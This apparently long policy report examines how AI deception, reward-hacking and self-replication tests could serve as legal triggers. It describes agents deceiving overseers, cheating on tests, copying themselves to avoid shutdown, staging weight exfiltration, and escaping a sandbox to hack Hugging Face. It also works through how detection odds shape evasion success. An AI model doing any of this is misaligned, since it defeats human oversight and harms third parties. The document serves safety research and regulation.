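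Other tests check whether an agent secretly pursues a goal that nobody assigned. The tester gives the agent a task and some tools, then compares what it was allowed to do with what it did and what it told people. METR rates real incidents in a similar way. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). An agent that deletes files without permission and then admits it has overreached without deceiving anyone. Both overreach and deception appear in 25 of the cases.

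An unauthorised action is overreach, and it counts as deception only if the agent also hides the action or misleads somebody about it. News reports often blur this distinction. For example, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

Other tests measure the skills that deception requires. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as what it has permission to do and who checks its work. Another is stealth, the ability to act without the checkers noticing. Testers usually tell the model explicitly to use these skills, so the tests measure its capability rather than its propensity to use them.

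### One transcript under several definitions

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files for programmers' tools to reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A test for false statements would not count this as deception, because the agent said nothing about the file. The definition in *AI Deception* might, because ending the task is a signal from which the user reasonably infers that the job went well, and the agent gains a completed task. Whether the definition applies depends on what the agent believed. The run counts as deception if the agent had seen that the other team was using the file, since the user's belief then conflicts with the agent's own, but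 only as carelessness if the agent never checked.

Some researchers think that deception also requires an intention to mislead, a requirement that *AI Deception* calls the central dispute over the definition. They would need evidence that the agent skipped the report to hide the deletion, which might appear in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The agent's silence would be deceptive if that reasoning mentioned avoiding complaints, but not if the agent had forgotten about the report. Either way, the agent would do poorly on a test of stealth, because the other team was likely to notice the missing file.

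Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by requiring disclosure. If an agent's instructions tell it to report every deletion that affects other people, an inspector can check whether it did so without establishing what it believed or intended. This test would treat some careless agents as deceptive, which is acceptable if the consequence is an investigation.

The definition of deception also affects how many models a trigger covers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A trigger that treated cheating itself as deception would have covered all five, while one that required a model to conceal its cheating when questioned would have covered most of them.

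### Scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive

In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known early tests of this kind. The researchers gave leading models of the time a goal and a set of files. The files showed that the model's developers had plans that conflicted with its goal, and the model had a chance to respond in secret. Apollo called the covert pursuit of such a goal scheming. Several models schemed in at least some scenarios, and some continued to deceive the researchers when questioned afterwards.

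Critics objected that in many runs the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, so a covert action might have been a form of obedience. Some models occasionally schemed without this instruction, which is harder to explain as obedience. All of these models are now obsolete, and the results are weak evidence of how today's models tend to behave. But they did show that a language model could find a reason to deceive in its working materials and act on it without being told to lie.

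In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI jointly studied whether training could remove the tendency. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider written rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. Part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests, since the researchers found that this also made covert actions less likely.

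Even a low rate of covert actions can matter when people use a model very often. If training cut the rate from 10% of test runs to 0.5%, a company with a million runs a day would still have 5,000 covert actions daily, assuming that ordinary work prompted them as often as the test did. The true number would be lower, because the researchers chose scenarios to provoke the behaviour and ordinary work almost certainly prompts it far less often. The test results aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

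### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating

The most recent public comparison across companies, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The tracker launched in early December 2026. It places each agent in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. By Faisal's definition, an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal by means that defeat the goal's purpose, or oversteps a limit it should have respected. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for 20 models, and the table shows eight of them. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

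| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, at least between the top and bottom of the table. Models from the same company also differ. One of Google's current models cheats more than twice as much as another, and an older one cheats far more than either. Cheating therefore seems to depend heavily on how a developer trained each model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking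 whether each item is fair.

Cheating is related to deception, but either can occur without the other. An agent that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes, and then tells the user exactly what it did, has cheated without deceiving the user. Often cheating only produces a wrong automatic score, and no person comes to believe anything false. An agent can also deceive without cheating, for example by doing its assigned work properly but lying about a mistake it made along the way. The build-cache run counts as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, whatever it believed about the file.

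There is still some reason to treat cheating as a warning. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents low-stakes cheating as a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. Anthropic found some support for this in August. According to InternetUA's summary of the study, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But this does not establish that a model with a cheating rate of 8% deceives its overseers more often than one with a rate of 4%, and a regulator would need evidence of that kind to use the tracker as a measure of deception.

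Gray Swan's other tests show how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and its rates were 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulating users' choices). All three behaviours relate to honesty, but if a law set a limit of 20% for "deceptive behaviour", the model would be below it for cheating and sycophancy and above it for dark patterns.

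### Why a tendency makes a poor trigger

A test used as a legal trigger should give the same result when a second tester repeats it, and that result should stay true long enough to act on. Measurements of a model's tendencies meet both requirements poorly.

The measured rate of scheming depends on how the task is worded. Apollo's instruction to pursue a goal above everything else made scheming more likely, and a tester who wanted a low rate could leave it out. A statute could prescribe the exact prompts, but developers would then know what to train against, and a model might behave well only on those prompts.

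Further training can also change a tendency quickly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas too. A developer could add that much bad data by accident in a routine update, and so could a business that adapts the model to its own needs. The official test result would then describe a model that was no longer in use. Apollo and OpenAI found that training can also reduce the tendency, so a developer whose model exceeded a limit could retrain it until it passed. That would be welcome if the tendency had gone, but the test alone could not show whether it had or whether the model had only learned to behave well in tests.

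The average also depends on which scenarios are tested. A model would match Gray Swan's average of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra if it cheated in 20% of runs in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see cheating in about 20% of runs with the first model and 0.8% with the second. If the testers cut the set to ten scenarios and kept the bad one, the first model's average would rise to 2% while the second's stayed at 0.8%. The first model would then exceed a legal limit of 1%, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

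Real incidents avoid the artificial scenarios, but counting them doesn't show how often a model deceives. METR's list has 25 cases with both overreach and deception, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each. A widely used model will probably collect more incidents than a little-used one even if it is more honest, and a company that monitors its agents well will find more incidents than one that hardly looks.

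Tests of tendency can still give a regulator grounds to act. If a model conceals its actions in half of all runs, a law could require the developer to investigate and report the cause. A low rate is much weaker evidence, because the model may be honest, the scenarios may have been mild, or the model may have recognised the test. A low rate should therefore not release a developer from any duty.

### Skill as an alternative

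Skills are more stable, so a model that can work out who reviews its actions will usually still be able to do so after a small change of wording or a routine update. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of situational awareness and stealth. The situational awareness tests required models to discover facts about themselves and their surroundings and use them to complete a task. The stealth tests required models to reach a set objective without alerting their overseers. The researchers concluded that none of the leading models of the time had a worrying level of either skill.

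Google DeepMind had already linked these skills to loss of control in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework described levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal, including steps the developer would not want. A model would reach the baseline level when this ability gave it enough situational awareness and stealth that it might undermine human control without further safeguards. Google called these levels exploratory, meant them only as illustrations and set no criteria for acceptable risk.

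Google DeepMind published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It replaces the instrumental-reasoning levels with a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that tracked levels are for significant harm and sit below the critical levels, which are for severe harm. Reaching a tracked level triggers a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to that lesser harm.

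Google has thus turned an illustration into a working trigger based on a model's skills, though only Google applies it. The company seems to accept that these skills alone are not enough to cause a catastrophe, since it placed the trigger on the lower tier. A stealthy model would still need a reason to act against its developer and access to something worth attacking.

The larger difficulty is that useful models need much the same skills as deceptive ones. An agent that maintains a company's software has to know what permissions it has, which changes a colleague must approve and what that colleague is likely to question. Developers train for these skills because customers want them. Stealth is more specialised, but it draws on planning and on predicting what other people will notice, and both improve as models become generally more capable. Suppose that 16 of 20 frontier models pass a skill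 test and that one of the 16 would actually deceive its overseers. A trigger based on that test would apply to all 16, including the 15 that would not deceive their overseers.

### What failing a skill test can prove

A skill test may be more useful when a model fails it. Phuong and colleagues proposed that developers use such failures as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If deceiving overseers undetected requires situational awareness and stealth, a model that lacks these skills could not do it, whatever its tendencies. The developer would then not have to prove that the model is honest, which nobody knows how to do.

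This reply meets the objection that the skills are common, but only while some frontier models still lack them. It also depends on what the developer does after catching a model. Take a model that can hide a harmful action in 5% of attempts. If the developer withdraws it the first time it is caught, the model has to succeed at its first attempt, and it will fail 95% of the time. If the developer only blocks each action it detects and lets the model carry on, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

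1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92,

provided the attempts are independent. But if the harm required five hidden actions in a row, and one detection ended the matter, the chance would be 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. The same test score can therefore support a strong claim of safety or almost none. A law that accepted such claims would have to examine the developer's monitoring and its response to an alarm together with the model.

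The quality of monitoring can also change after the test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model underperformed on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this possibility in connection with chemical and biological weapons.

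### Anthropic's case about covert capabilities

Anthropic made an argument of this type for its own models in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings mainly concerns Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The argument has eight claims. The first is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.

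Anthropic's case also rests on other claims. The next three are about tendency: the misalignment it knows of should do little harm, undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should also do little harm. Two more claims concern safeguards. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

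Unlike a single test, this design can still support its conclusion if one claim turns out to be wrong. But the claims are not equally strong. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment in internal use, and only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment, the case that people worry about most. In that case, most of the reassurance has to come from the claims that the models lack covert skill and that such misalignment is very unlikely.

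Anthropic supports the second of these with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the models' particular training, and the results of its alignment assessment. It says that each line makes severe or pervasive hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that overall such misalignment is "very unlikely". Weaker lines of evidence can reasonably support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent lines lower the odds to 1 to 4 × 3^4, or 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as one, and the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If Anthropic's models behaved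 well whenever they recognised a test, both the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models might well be misleading.

Anthropic lists several ways the argument could fail. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Models may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful. The first two directly concern the claim about skill. If stealth can increase sharply from one model to the next, a test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one, and each new model needs its own test before the company's staff start to use it.

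In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. A review on these terms can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence the company presents, but not whether the company's testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's covert skills, and the first claim depends on their having done so.

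METR (2026) had more evidence for its March review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, including the unredacted sabotage report and other materials from Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected that there was more.

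METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but it comes too late for a legal test of whether a company may release a model. It is even weaker for internal use, because outsiders may never hear of an incident.

### How a statute could use these tests

Legislators could use skill tests to grant exemptions. A law might presume that every model above a compute threshold can deceive its overseers, and require its developer to monitor what it does, including inside the company. The developer could obtain lighter duties by showing that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to do so. Providers can already rebut the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk in a similar way. Both approaches have the weakness that the developer gains from a low score. A public authority, or testers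 it trusts, would therefore have to carry out the elicitation for an exemption. The exemption would also have to lapse after a substantial update to the model or to the monitoring.

In separate tests of tendency, a high rate of concealment could lead to an investigation even if the model had failed the skill tests, since clumsy deception is still a sign that something went wrong in training. If every frontier model eventually passed the skill tests, no developer would qualify for the exemption. The law would then impose a general duty to monitor, and whether a developer had that duty would depend only on compute.

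## Testing whether a model can copy itself and escape

Testers usually measure a frontier model's ability to escape by dividing the escape into stages and simulating each one. Letting the model try on the open internet would be unsafe, because it might be impossible to recall a copy that got away.

### The four stages of self-replication

To run somewhere else, a model first needs computing resources. It might rent a server, which takes money and often proof of identity. Next it must obtain its own weights, which a company normally keeps on protected storage. It then has to set up a working copy on the new computer, including the software that runs the weights and the scaffold that lets the model act. Finally, the copy has to keep running when bills come due or someone starts looking for it.

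Obtaining the weights of an open-weight model takes no skill, because anyone can download them. For a closed model, obtaining the weights may be the hardest stage, and it is the only one that takes place inside the developer's own systems. A closed model that sent its weights to a stranger would have exfiltrated itself even if it could not complete any other stage, since the stranger could do the rest.

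### From METR's first tests to RepliBench

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran some of the first tests of this kind in 2023. It gave 12 tasks to four simple agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but these results are too old to show what current models can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger set, RepliBench, in April 2025, with 20 families of tasks spread over the four stages. Some tasks require a model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first results, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families.

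That score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable if a model could fail nine times without anyone noticing, but it greatly overstates the model's chances if the first failure would lead someone to shut it down.

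According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations rose from less than 5% for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at getting money and computing resources, but they struggled to set up copies on other computers and keep access to those computers.

AISI's tasks are simpler than the real actions they imitate, and to escape, a model would have to complete several of those actions in a row without detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. But the published trend ends in 2025, when the longest tasks that models could do took people a few hours. Models can now finish tasks that take people a working week, so the later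 stages have probably become easier for them.

Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight frontier models on five tasks, and they succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65%. It also places models on graded scales of ability, and no model got beyond level 2. The 65% is not directly comparable to AISI's figure of just over 60%, because the tasks and the way of counting differ. A statute that set its threshold at "60% on a self-replication test" would therefore mean little unless it named the test.

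### The Fudan claims

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai made the boldest early claim. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already replicate themselves, although OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and found little risk.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested many more models in the follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each of 32 agents to copy itself to another machine, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy was running and answering requests. By this standard, 11 of the 32 agents succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

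Critics object that the researchers gave the agents the hardest parts of self-replication. The study defines self-replication as making a copy on a device the system already "has access to". The agents still had to log in and install missing software, but they did not need to rent or break into a computer. They also had access to the weights, because the researchers chose mainly open-weight models that they could run themselves. The study is therefore good evidence about setting up a copy, but almost no evidence about whether a closed model could get its weights past a company's security.

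OpenAI and Google had tested a wider range of skills, which largely explains why their results disagree with Fudan's. The Fudan result still matters. The agents had an instruction but no human assistance, so 11 of them had crossed the Beijing red line of 2024 if it is read literally, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The red line's drafters probably had something more dangerous in mind but did not specify it.

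Pan and colleagues also describe trials in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. AISI wrote in its trends report that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two statements can be reconciled because the Fudan researchers had built a situation that gave the agent a reason to copy itself. Their trials show that such a situation can provoke this behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

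### Why stage scores do not give the overall chance

Suppose a model gets computing resources in 80% of attempts, obtains the weights in 50%, sets up a working copy in 70% and keeps it in operation in 60%. If the stages are independent and the model has one attempt at each, the whole escape succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168,

or about 17%. That sounds a good deal safer than the average stage score of 65%. But the calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt, and a model that fails to rent one server can often try another. With up to three attempts at each stage, the four chances rise to 99%, 88%, 97% and 94%, and the chance of escape to 79%.

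How many attempts a model gets depends on who is watching. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who stops the model for good, and that the model otherwise tries again. A stage with a success rate of p on each attempt then ends in success with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With the same model and stage scores, the overall chance stays at 17% if every failure raises an effective alarm (d = 1), but rises to 37% if half of them do and 80% if one in ten does.

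The stages may not be independent either. If the model gets confused in half of its runs, and all its failures at every stage occur in those runs, it would complete the whole escape in the other half, for an overall rate of 50% even without retries. Failures at different stages can also fall in different runs. For example, the cheapest servers are the easiest to get but may be too small to run the model, so success at the first stage would often lead to failure at the third. In the extreme case every run fails at some stage, which is possible here because the four failure rates add up to 140%. The success rate for a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50% with the same four scores.

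### Testing the whole chain

Testing the stages together avoids this problem. Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, did this in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy, from one instruction and without human help. The target was easy to break into, with a single simple weakness and no defences.

The agents based on Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The table gives the share of runs that produced a working copy. The first results column follows Air and colleagues in excluding runs in which the model refused to take part, and the second counts those runs as failures.

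| Model | Released | Success, refusals left out | Success, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and both companies have since released stronger ones. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50% on this test in the autumn of 2025, no frontier model would have been near it, but one would have been well above it by the spring. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and counting those runs as failures halves its score. For a capability trigger, it makes more sense to exclude refusals, because someone who stole the model could probably train it not to refuse.

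The test also revealed a failure that separate tests of each stage might miss. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as the agent, took full control of the target in 64% of its runs. It then had to hand over to a second agent to do the copying. That agent found the model files in only 26% of runs, and 19% of runs produced a working copy. A stage test that began with the files in place would have skipped the search for them.

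Some copies could repeat the process. In one trial, a smaller Qwen model was started once on a computer in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with each copy breaking into the next machine. The researchers had prepared the machines and told each copy where to find its next target, so the model was not spreading freely. But the trial makes a low success rate less reassuring, because the number of copies grows whenever each one produces more than one successor on average before someone removes it. A copy that gets 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would produce two successors on average.

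As in the Fudan work, the biggest gap in the study is that no agent had to take protected weights from a company. Air and colleagues showed that models can carry out most of the remaining steps when the target is weak, so the main obstacle for a closed model is the security around its weights.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped the sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get answers to the test.

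The main facts are well established, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated their own side of the incident and outside evaluators reviewed the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had access to the internet from 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

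The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Using so many agents raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of 700 had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%. These agents were not independent, however, because they shared tools and stolen credentials. Work left behind in one run could also help another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a different internal model that found key material from earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

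The agents did not exfiltrate themselves in this attack. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could shut them down, although it did not find and stop one little-used version from the same family until 29 July. In terms of the four stages, the agents showed that they could gain control of other people's computers and keep it for days. They did not show that they could take weights or set up a copy, and the servers they reached handled datasets and may not have been able to run a frontier model.

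### What earlier tests had indicated

Two models took part in the attack, and the published tests covered the less important one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had already found this model increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. But the main attacker was an unreleased research prototype, and the July tests were meant to measure its cyber skills. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with training that encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. A compute threshold would probably have treated the two models alike.

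Earlier models' results on the same benchmark gave only a rough warning. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the original study from May, in which GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 (17%). These results showed that the models could exploit real weaknesses, but gave little sign that a successor would attack the systems around the benchmark to find the answers.

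The better warnings came from the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI. In late May, staff saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without authorisation. An alarm on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took an internal service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. None of them was a test result, so a trigger based only on benchmark scores would have missed them all.

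### Whether anyone had to report it

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the reporting duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depend on a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. New York's duties had also not yet taken effect.

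Whether the attack met the California law's threshold is still arguable, because the clause on deceptive techniques requires only a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, not actual harm. One could argue that a model able to break out of a leading company's sandbox demonstrates such a risk, or that these agents were seeking test answers and that stealing them from a hosting company made mass casualties no more likely. It is also debatable whether evading the sandbox counts as deception and whether the exclusion for tests applies to a test of hacking. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the web page for a bill that would widen the duty, still called it unclear whether the attack had met the threshold.

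The uncertainty arises because the duty to report depends on the size of a possible disaster. A rule that required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to systems outside the company would have covered this attack without any estimate of deaths. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, made much the same point in a post on X that Booth cites, saying that the version New York's legislature first passed would have required disclosure.

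### What a trigger should measure

Leading companies once used self-replication as a trigger in their own policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. The company downgraded this capability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects releases. There are good reasons for these changes, since replication does no harm by itself and much of the skill involved overlaps with hacking, which companies test separately. But the timing is awkward, because the companies gave up the trigger just as their models were becoming able to meet it.

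A law that brought this trigger back would have to distinguish what a model can do from what its surroundings let it do. After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies revealed that their models had also hacked outsiders during tests, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given its model internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a previously unknown flaw. Both models hacked a company, so a trigger that counted every escape from a sandbox would treat them alike, even though only OpenAI's had shown that it could get through a barrier.

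Whether a model can obtain its own weights may depend more on the developer's security than on the model's abilities. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second would take just under three hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than eleven days, which gives staff much more time to notice. If a law were triggered only when a model could get its weights out of its own developer's systems, the same model might trigger it at one company but not at another. A developer could also avoid the trigger by changing a network setting, even though the model would be just as capable if someone moved it or the setting lapsed.

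The trigger itself should therefore measure the model in a standard environment, with the same defences, number of agents, computing budget and number of attempts for every developer. That makes results comparable and provides a common measure, like tonnage in the chemical directive. The environment would need dummy weights behind realistic protection, which neither the Fudan nor the Palisade test had. It would also need several levels of difficulty, so that a rise like the one from 6% to 81% does not make the test obsolete within a year.

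A separate test of the developer's actual security would then help decide how much protection it must add. The test should check whether anyone responds to an alarm, given what happened at OpenAI in June. Open-weight models need different treatment because there is nothing to exfiltrate and no developer's security to test. Only the other three stages matter for them, and the regulator would have to review the result before publication because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

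Neither of these tests measures whether a model would try to escape. OpenAI at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. AISI has tried to measure that tendency without depending on anyone's security. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole computer environment, so no action had any real effect. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Such simulations are useful for comparing models, but an attack that works in one might fail against a real system, and the rates have the same weaknesses as other measurements of tendency.

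Simulation is also safer. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A standard test of escape would need a real computer environment and realistic defences, and would be most dangerous with models that are good at escaping. A law requiring such tests would also have to set security standards for the testers.

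## What a test result can and cannot show

A model that breaks out of a test environment even once has shown that it can. If it fails thirty times, the testers know only that it did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions they gave it. Someone with better tools might get a different result from the same model. High scores are therefore stronger evidence than low ones, and a law that treats them alike gives low scores too much weight.

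In June, METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve. But METR could not find the upper bound, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

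Testers can't tell from the record of a failed run what the model would have done with another week or a better scaffold. A success can also mislead, if the model found the answers somewhere or the testers had already done the hard part of the task, but testers can usually check for this by reading the record.

### The steps from a score to a danger

Suppose a model scores 60% on a self-replication test, and a regulator wants to conclude that the model is dangerous. The regulator has to assume that the model would score about the same on a repeat of the test, that 60% is close to its best, and that it was trying. The test must also measure self-replication and not something easier, and the skill must carry over to real computers with real defences. Finally, the model or someone using it must have a reason and an opportunity to use the skill.

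Each of these assumptions can fail. Weak elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) make a score too low, leaked answers and artificially easy tasks make it too high, and chance can move it in either direction. A regulator therefore can't correct for all these errors by adding a few points to every score.

Companies often rely on judgement to decide whether a test result reaches a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic reported higher scores on its biological tests and decided that the model had not reached the next threshold, but did not say what score would have reached it. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks most such decisions are good. The complaint still matters for a law, because an inspector cannot check a decision against an unwritten standard.

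### Zero successes in n runs

Chance is the easiest source of error to calculate. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of succeeding in every run and that the runs are independent. The probability that it fails in all n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

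p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

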